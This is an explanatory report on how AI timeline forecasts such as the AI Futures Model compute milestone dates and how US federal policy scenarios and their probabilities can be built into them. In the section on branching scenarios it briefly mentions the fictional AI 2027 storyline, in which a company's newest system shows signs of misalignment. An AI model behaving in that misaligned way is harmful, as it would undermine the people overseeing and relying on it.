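# Representing US policy scenarios in quantitative AI timeline models

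## What an AI timeline model computes

An AI timeline model estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, called a milestone. Its main inputs are computing power (compute), the labour of researchers and of the AI systems that now do part of their work, and algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of methods that get the same performance from less compute. Its output is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance that the milestone will have been reached by any given date.

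Federal rules could shift that distribution, for instance by limiting how much compute a company may use to build better AI. Estimating the size of the shift requires knowing which parts of the model a rule would affect. The AI Futures Model is among the most detailed timeline models, and several published estimates of how long a US rule would delay AI come from it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

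### Milestones and the unit of capability

The model's milestones get progressively harder. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as good enough at AI research that a company would prefer it alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The model simulates skill at AI research in some detail, but its builders call the conversion of that skill into general ability very rough in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A TED-AI date therefore deserves less trust than an AC date from the same run.

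To measure the distance to a milestone, the model uses effective compute: training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a gain in efficiency counts as more compute. More exactly, it is the amount of compute a developer would need to match the best model of some date using a fixed, present-day training process. In symbols,

E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

where C is training compute and S is software efficiency. If a developer triples its compute in a year while its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

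The August revision displays capability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In the model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the score. In August 2026 the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project concedes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". Companies now use compute in several ways that a single total does not distinguish.

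### How much effective compute an Automated Coder needs

Nobody can measure this requirement directly, so the modellers infer it from observable trends. The original version used time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the coding tasks that an AI completes with about 50% success. The modellers took measurements published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and extrapolated them to the horizon they thought an AC would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found this method usable but weak. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree sharply about whether each doubling is easier than the last.

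They now put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. A simple version of the method needs only a doubling time d, the uplift today and the uplift at AC:

months to AC = d × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs make that date most uncertain.

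| Input changed | Months to AC | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The alternative values all come from evidence that Lifland and colleagues discuss. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its sample biased the estimate downward because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, though employees may well overrate their own tools. Switching between these two estimates of current uplift changes the model's answer by more than two and a half years, while raising the uplift required at AC from 20 to 32 changes it by less than four months.

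A large speed-up does not by itself make engineers unnecessary. If AI did 95 percent of the coding instantly and people did the other 5 percent at their old pace, the team would be 20 times as fast but would still need its engineers. One reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on the August post. The full model addresses it by giving coding tasks a range of difficulty, along a curve that reaches complete automation at some finite level of capability. The present uplift and the present doubling time each fix one property of that curve, and the modellers can then read off the level at which AI does every task. In the median case, the uplift at that point is 32. The result still depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and no survey of today's engineers can show how hard the last few percent of tasks will be to automate.

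The remaining method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The modellers extend that relation, assuming slower growth than in the past, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches AC. Because the method ties revenue to capability instead of the calendar, a slowdown in data-centre construction also slows the forecast. The method leaves out other reasons for revenue to rise, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

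Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. For Kokotajlo, all three gave nearly the same AC date. That agreement is some evidence for the date, but the same person chose the parameters for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

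### The feedback from AI doing AI research

Extending a trend leaves out the effect of AI on the trend itself, and most of the model's machinery exists to put that effect back. In each step of a simulation, effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do. The model combines human and AI coding labour across the tasks, treating one task as a poor substitute for another, so that the tasks AI cannot do hold back the total. Coding labour and the compute available for experiments together give experiment throughput. The model multiplies throughput by research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The product is research effort, R, and it raises software efficiency:

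dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Here β measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and improves its taste, and these in turn raise software efficiency further.

The loop accelerates if research effort, R, grows faster than S^β, because dividing the equation by S gives software efficiency a growth rate of R ÷ S^β. If compute and coding labour stay fixed and research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, research effort rises as S^m and the growth rate changes as S^(m−β). Each doubling of efficiency then arrives sooner than the last if m is larger than β, while if m is smaller, improvement continues but slows down unless companies add compute. Under Lifland's parameters for the December 2025 version, the accelerating case had a 38 percent chance.

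Coding labour alone cannot produce a runaway of this kind, because experiments need chips as well as code. A company with unlimited automated coders would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. It is unclear how much this would limit progress. The modellers' 90 percent interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201 times. When AI labour is abundant, a limit on research compute could therefore slow progress a great deal or only a little.

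This part of the model proved too slow in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. The group then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, which moved the model's median date for SAR earlier, to February 2027. Requiring the histories to also match a smaller acceleration in May 2026 moved the date later. The group has not settled which assumption caused the error. Estimates of a rule's effect are therefore uncertain too, because how much a rule can interrupt depends on the strength of the feedback.

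### The simulated training run

Earlier versions of the timeline model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI models with newly discovered algorithms, even though a better training method brings no gain until a model has been trained with it. The August revision explicitly simulates the training run of the leading AI model, which makes very fast progress after AC less likely.

The AI Futures Project made the change while studying a proposed international slowdown. With a simulated training run, a modeller can represent a rule that cuts the run's compute or one that keeps the finished model out of AI research for a time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes simulations of both. In one, companies must devote 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities.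 The simulation counts another 5 percent as capabilities compute because safety research also improves capabilities somewhat. In another, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), who are outside the group, added a waiting period to the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

### Why a median is not a predicted year

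One run of the model, with one value for each parameter, gives one arrival date. Since nobody knows the right values, the modellers specify a range for each parameter, draw one value from each at random, run the model, and repeat many times. The spread of arrival dates is the model's forecast. Each modeller then adjusts this forecast for whatever the model leaves out.

Lifland and colleagues published these adjusted forecasts for AC in August. They have since moved to earlier dates, but the spread shows that a median conveys little on its own.

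| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, but the same forecast gave a 10 percent chance of AC within a year and a 10 percent chance of its arriving after October 2070. The long right tail also makes summary statistics differ from one another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, the single most likely year, from the median date, by which the milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Both can differ from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Several news reports compared the modal year behind *AI 2027* with a later output from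 median parameters, and so overstated how far the forecasters had pushed back their timelines. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

Someone measuring a policy's effect can make the same mistake. The delay is the difference between a milestone's date with a rule and its date without it, and both dates must be the same statistic from the same set of assumptions. Adjustments to a model's output can also distort the comparison. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030, which Halstead considered too confident and lowered to 60 percent. Comparing that published forecast with an unadjusted simulation of a rule would attribute part of Halstead's adjustment to the rule.

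### Earlier forecasts based on compute

Forecasters were extrapolating compute long before they had useful benchmarks of AI ability. In 1988, Hans Moravec compared computers with the processing speed of the human brain and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, took a weighted average of several biologically inspired guesses at the compute needed to train human-level AI, then calculated when developers would have that much effective compute. Its median was about 2050. Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, added the feedback from AI to research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The AI Futures Model keeps effective compute and the feedback, but bases its compute requirement on the observed performance of AI systems instead of on the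 brain.

Cotra's date now looks some two decades late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200 percent. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. The structure had held up well. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched component, but still gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical medians.

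### Where policy enters

A timeline model's headline date can depend on an assumption about policy. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors were assuming there would be none.

A modeller can also represent a rule as a change to an input, such as the compute available for training or the age of the models that may assist research. In the simple uplift calculation, a rule that lengthened the doubling time from five months to six would delay AC by about four months.

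Finally, a model can represent policy as a set of weighted scenarios. The forecaster describes several possible sets of federal rules, estimates a date distribution under each, and combines the distributions, weighting each by how likely its rules are.

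## Choosing what the forecast assumes about policy

Before setting any parameters, a forecaster has to decide whether the published date should allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. A no-slowdown forecast assumes they won't, while an all-in forecast includes the chance and effect of a slowdown. A forecaster can also write separate branches that each trace the consequences of a different policy. The choice can move the median date by a year or more even when forecasters agree about the technology, and headlines often leave it out.

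### Assuming no slowdown

The AI Futures Project switched to no-slowdown forecasts in August 2026. Its forecasters had previously differed on whether to assume no slowdown, so their earlier medians may rest on different assumptions. They said they made the change because forecasting the fastest feasible pace is more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

A forecast that assumes no policy slowdown keeps technical estimates separate from political ones. A modeller can check growth in compute or coding uplift against data, but the chance that Congress passes a law is a political judgment, and a single number that mixes the two is hard to correct when one turns out wrong. An official deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know what will happen otherwise. If the forecast already assumes that the official will probably act, the milestone looks further away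 and the case for acting looks weaker. Estimates of delay also need a no-slowdown baseline. Someone who adds a rule's twelve-month delay to a median that already allows for some chance of such a rule counts part of that delay twice.

The most prominent forecasts of this kind came out in a November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, who all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given SAR only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

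Besides the full model, the group used several simple extrapolations. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in AI's research taste put SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work put SAR in mid-2028. Neither method has an input for policy, so each could only give a no-slowdown date.

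The wording of the condition affects which scenarios the forecast covers. In August the condition was development "as fast as is technically feasible", and in November it was the absence of a substantial deliberate slowdown. Read strictly, the August wording includes a government crash programme, which might go faster than companies would on their own. The November wording is compatible with companies carrying on as they are. Both versions leave out new, deliberate restraint but still include existing policy. Export controls on chips and permits for power plants already affect how fast compute grows, so a model that extends the compute trend carries those policies forward.

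The forecast also becomes untestable if the restraint happens. In the November post, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least substantial pacing, because they thought companies were not on track to align a SAR. If companies took that advice and no SAR appeared in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. People could also disagree about whether the condition had failed, since "substantial" has no stated threshold and a six-month pause at one company might or might not count. A tighter condition would be that no law or company commitment delays the leading developer's training runs by more than three months in total.

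Readers easily forget that the forecast is conditional. The title of the November post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and doesn't mention the condition. Anyone who wants an unconditional forecast has to lower the probability to account for a possible slowdown. If a reader sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028, the range of 35 to 65 percent falls to about 25 to 45 percent.

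### Including the chance of a slowdown

Someone choosing a career or a pension plan needs an all-in forecast, which estimates when the technology will arrive in the world as it is, politics included. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch (now Epoch AI), published an all-in forecast for transformative AI in May 2023. Barnett defined the arrival of transformative AI by its effects, as the first year in which world output or energy use exceeded its previous peak by more than 30 percent, or fewer than a billion people remained alive.

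Barnett started from a central estimate that training such a system with 2023 algorithms would take about 10³² operations, give or take a factor of a thousand. Barnett thought the system would probably arrive within 15 years, by 2038, if there were no long delays or disasters such as war. The overall median was later, 2045, to allow for the substantial regulation Barnett expected and for the chance that the model was wrong.

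The two dates don't show how much of the difference was due to regulation, because regulation was only one item on Barnett's list. The earlier forecast also assumed no war between great powers, no global depression and no basic error in Barnett's picture of the world. But Barnett published both versions, so a reader who disagreed about the politics could at least start from the earlier one.

The published probabilities for early dates turned out to be too low even on Barnett's own assumptions. Barnett first gave transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving before 2030. One critic pointed out that Tom Davidson's model, run with fairly aggressive settings, gave 28 percent for full automation by then. Barnett answered that the main difference was that Davidson's model assumed no regulation, coordinated delay or war. The critic replied that this could not explain a fourteenfold gap, because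 there was at least a 20 percent chance that none of those things would cause a significant delay. The reply relies on a simple limit:

all-in chance by a date ≥ chance of no slowdown × chance by that date if there is no slowdown

With the critic's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.28, or 5.6 percent. Barnett had other grounds for a lower figure, including slow progress in robotics, but agreed that 3 to 6 percent would have been more reasonable. The published figure rose to 5 percent and later to 18 percent. The same check works on any all-in forecast. Expecting regulation can lower the probability of early dates, but it cannot bring that probability close to zero unless the forecaster is nearly certain that regulation will come in time and work.

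The critic also thought that governments might well restrict the wide use of AI, but was much less sure that they would slow research inside companies, which mattered most. Barnett's milestone required a jump in world output or energy use, or a catastrophe, so restrictions on AI use could delay it considerably. They might hardly affect a milestone such as SAR, which a company could reach without selling anything.

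Another participant in the discussion wanted regulation left out because a forecast meant to argue for regulation should show what happens without it. Barnett replied that the purpose was only to predict the future. Both positions are reasonable, but they require different forecasts.

All-in forecasts can also go out of date when either technology or politics changes. Barnett wrote when substantial regulation looked likely. By June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described US policy as having moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach. Even someone who accepted all of Barnett's technical assumptions would have had to revise the 2045 median because of this policy change.

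### How identical technical beliefs produce different medians

Suppose two forecasters agree on every technical question, including how soon a milestone would arrive with no slowdown and how soon it would arrive if the federal government imposed a strict one. Both give a strict slowdown a 40 percent chance. The figures below are invented, and the last column is an average of the other two, with a weight of 60 percent on no slowdown and 40 percent on a strict slowdown.

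| Chance of the milestone by the end of | No slowdown | Strict slowdown | All-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2028 | 70% | 25% | 52% |
| 2029 | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| 2030 | 86% | 55% | 74% |

Two experts who agree about everything can publish medians almost a year apart if one reports a no-slowdown median (the end of 2027) and the other an all-in median (around November 2028). A newspaper could mistake this difference for a disagreement.

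Two all-in forecasters can also differ only because they disagree about which policies are likely. Someone who agreed with the first two columns but gave the slowdown a 10 percent chance would have a median of about March 2028.

If Congress then enacted the slowdown, the all-in forecaster would switch to the middle column and move the median to mid-2030. The no-slowdown forecaster would change nothing, because the law provides no new evidence about how fast AI could have advanced without it. A reader who did not know which kind of forecast each expert had made might think the first had overreacted to the news and the second had ignored it.

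Agreement between forecasts can mislead in the same way. A forecaster who expected slower technical progress and no policy slowdown might also publish a median of November 2028. The two medians would diverge as soon as the law passed or clearly failed.

### Writing separate branches

A branching scenario makes the politics explicit because the author has to say who does what. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings. They differ in whether the leading AI company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, keeps racing or slows down after signs that its newest system is misaligned. The authors wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending either ending.

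AI 2027 makes predictions that can be checked up to the point where it splits into two endings. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. It counted the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, partly because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects under state direction, as the scenario had predicted. The endings are harder to grade because companies race in one and slow down in the other, so either outcome would match one of them. Unless the forecast includes a probability for each ending, neither outcome can count against it.

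A branch without a probability can describe what would follow from a policy, but it is not a forecast, because readers can't use it to work out a median or judge how surprised to be if something else happens. Detail makes the problem worse, since a vivid story feels more likely even though each added event lowers its probability. A story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, has only about a 35 percent chance of happening as written. The dates in a branch also need not match what its authors expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower.

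The UK Government Office for Science deliberately avoided the question of probability when it wrote five scenarios for 2030. They range from "Slow Burn", where AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", where it beats experts at virtually all of them. None includes any intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. That makes sense for a government, which chooses its own policy and has little need to predict it.

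The scenarios still include other countries' policies. "Augmented Growth" assumes international standards that keep most systems secure, and in "Take-Off" competition takes priority over safety, so these scenarios cannot serve as a policy-free baseline for the United States.

Giving each of the five scenarios a 20 percent chance would also be a mistake. The office did not estimate their likelihood, which it considered outside the scope of the work, and it says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. For the original set, developed in 2023, its team combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and discarded the incoherent ones. Experts then voted on the remaining 13, choosing five for diversity and informativeness rather than for likelihood. Selecting for diversity tends to favor futures near the extremes. The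 office used the same method for the 2026 set, with six uncertainties.

Some analysts think planners worry too much about probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compares AI scenarios with military contingency plans. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is sound advice about preparation, because a government can draft an emergency plan for the "Take-Off" scenario without knowing whether its chance is 5 percent or 50. But deciding how much to budget for that plan, or estimating a date, does require probabilities.

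Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic conditions. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show whether any decision would change it. A branch with its own distribution of dates meets that need because it is a conditional forecast. If the forecaster also weights the branches, they can be combined into an all-in forecast. Other forecasters could use *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an internationally agreed slowdown, as one of these branches.

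### Working out what a headline assumes

Many published dates come with no statement about policy. A reader can usually classify one by asking three things:

1. Does the author give a probability of reaching the milestone by some date? If not, it is a scenario.
2. Would the author have to change the number if Congress passed a strict slowdown law tomorrow? If so, the forecast is all-in. If not, it assumes no slowdown.
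3. Does the milestone require AI to be on sale or in wide use? If so, rules about products can move the date even if no rule touches research.

The third question can matter a lot. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

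The policy assumptions behind the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts are harder to determine. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panellists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, but it states no assumption about policy. Since the question was about what will happen, a careful panellist would have allowed for regulation, but others may have thought only about technology. The definition also requires the system to be commercially available, so a ban on selling it would delay the milestone even if a company had one running internally.

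The panel's date has one explicit condition, unrelated to policy, which is that the milestone arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). Experts put the conditional probability at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

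The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that at least some of the lateness comes from caution about technology, so such late dates aren't clear evidence that the panel expects heavy regulation. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

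The institute's next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a separate question on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The answers give a date for the restriction but don't show how much it would delay general intelligence, so nobody can use them to convert the panel's 2050 forecast into a no-slowdown date.

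## Defining US policy scenarios and giving them weights

An all-in forecast averages over the federal rules that might be in force, so each possible future must fall into exactly one policy scenario. Otherwise, the forecast will count some futures twice or omit others. A forecaster can ensure this by ranking rules by how much they restrict AI development and classifying each future by its strictest rule.

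### Five scenarios

The scenarios below concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

| Scenario | Strictest federal rule in force on the chosen date |
|---|---|
| No binding rule | Nothing makes a developer do what it would not otherwise do |
| Testing duties | Developers must disclose, test or admit auditors, but decide for themselves when to release |
| Release control | An official can stop a model from reaching US customers |
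| Research limits | The law restricts how developers train models or use them for AI research |
| Pause | No developer may train a model more capable than existing ones |

A future belongs in the lowest row of the table whose description fits it. A law that requires audits and lets an official block releases counts as release control. The classification depends on the date, because the same future could contain a pause in 2028 and no rule in 2030.

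Some proposals lie close to the border between two categories. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, would carry it out and could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The evaluation would be mandatory, but the proposal still belongs under testing duties. It would count as release control if CAISI could veto a release.

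*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to slow AI development: limiting inputs such as compute, requiring developers to pass safety standards before going further, and capping how much progress they may make in a given time. All three are research limits, though a safety standard that applied only to products would be release control. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to adopt "speed limits", which are also research limits.

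A law can also be mandatory without changing what companies do. CAISI already has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so a statute that only wrote those agreements into law would leave these companies in the "no binding rule" scenario.

Modelers need to decide separately how to represent export rules. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The directive was binding, but US customers could still use the models. The simplest approach is to include export rules in the baseline, along with chip controls, and use the five scenarios only for domestic rules. A directive that barred a company's own foreign researchers from using its models would be an exception,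 since it would restrict AI research directly.

### Why party control makes a poor scenario

A timeline model has no input for the party in power, so a policy scenario has to specify whether a company may start a training run or use its newest model for research. Polls and betting markets already supply probabilities for elections, but these can't be used directly as scenario probabilities because either party could adopt several different policies on training and research use.

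Democrats and their allies disagree widely on AI policy. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that, in late November 2026, Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside AI companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted Congress to halt advanced AI development. Kelly's proposal would probably lead to testing requirements. A model that grouped it with Sanders's pause as "Democratic policy" would have to average a delay close to zero with a very long one.

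Party labels are a poor way to define policy scenarios, partly because some proposals come from both parties. The most developed bill of 2026 was a draft by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. From January 2027, a Republican president will also face a Democratic Congress, so neither party label will describe the government. Party control is still useful in the forecast as evidence of how likely each scenario is.

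### Federal policy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute restricts how companies develop, test or release frontier models. Federal action has mostly targeted state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

The administration came closer to mandatory rules in the spring. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order that would hold such models back until developers had proved them safe. The June order only invited companies to give the government early access. CSIS concludes that the administration is still firmly deregulatory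 but a sufficiently capable model can push it towards intervention.

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. A federal testing law might therefore add little to what the largest companies must already do. It could even reduce their duties if it overrode stricter state laws.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, shows how a single bill can add some duties and remove others. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text with twice-yearly audits of frontier developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that the bill would also write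 existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Lawmakers had introduced dozens of other bills by mid-September, some meant to help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. That month McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but unlikely to do so quickly. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

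Democrats then won both chambers on November 3. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. That is enough to schedule hearings and pass bills in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need up to six Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need up to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives.

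The new majority's plans include independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm, and protection from electricity costs linked to data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Only the testing bills would clearly change the policy scenario. A month after the election, the incoming majority was arguing that AI's rapid development demanded action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

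President Donald Trump's position is less clear. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and in September called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". None of these remarks alone justifies a large change in a scenario's weight. Together they suggest that Trump might sign a modest testing law but would probably veto any bill that slowed research.

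A bill can also become law without the president's backing. Claims Journal quotes an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a routine bill that Congress has to pass every year.

### Base rates

The record so far gives a starting point for estimating the yearly chance of a new law. Congress passed no statute binding frontier developers in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and has passed none in 2026 with under four weeks left. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures. Four failed years give a chance of 1 in 6, or 17 percent a year. Counting Congresses instead of years gives two failures and a chance of 1 in 4 per Congress,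 or 13 percent a year.

Those figures depend much more on the formula than on the data. Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance before any evidence, which is high for an act of Congress. A common alternative, 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), gives 10 percent after four failed years.

The answer also depends on whether executive action counts as a binding rule. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, led the government to require developers to report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the order counts, the record is one success in four years, and Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33 percent. It should count in a timeline model, because developers have to comply whichever branch of government imposed the requirement.

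In other areas of technology, narrow bans on an obvious harm seem to advance more easily in Congress than rules for a whole industry. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. In November 2026 the Senate passed a bill against betting on war, assassination and individual deaths, the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*, 2026). By contrast, traders gave a broad cryptocurrency market bill only a 5 percent chance of becoming law (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*, 2026). The comparison is rough, and three bills cannot establish a rate, but they are a reason to give testing duties or release control a lower weight than "some law that mentions AI".

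### An expert panel's forecasts from 2023

Forecasters can also ask experts directly. In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development, held a two-day workshop on US policy. About 20 people took part, some of them professional forecasters and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers reported the median. They warned that the forecasts had only low to moderate resilience, meaning new information could easily change them.

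The panel thought meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely. The organisers used "meaningful" to mean that the action would noticeably reduce existential risk from AI.

| Federal rule | Deadline | Panel's forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | 2027 | 15% | Not adopted |
| Limits on access to models through their programming interfaces | 2027 | 7% | Not adopted |
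| Required reports of large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Adopted under Biden's order, then revoked |

The panel seems to have been right to be pessimistic about the two limits, which would have slowed developers the most, but it was too pessimistic about reporting. Biden signed the order about half a year after the workshop, using executive authority, without a new vote in Congress.

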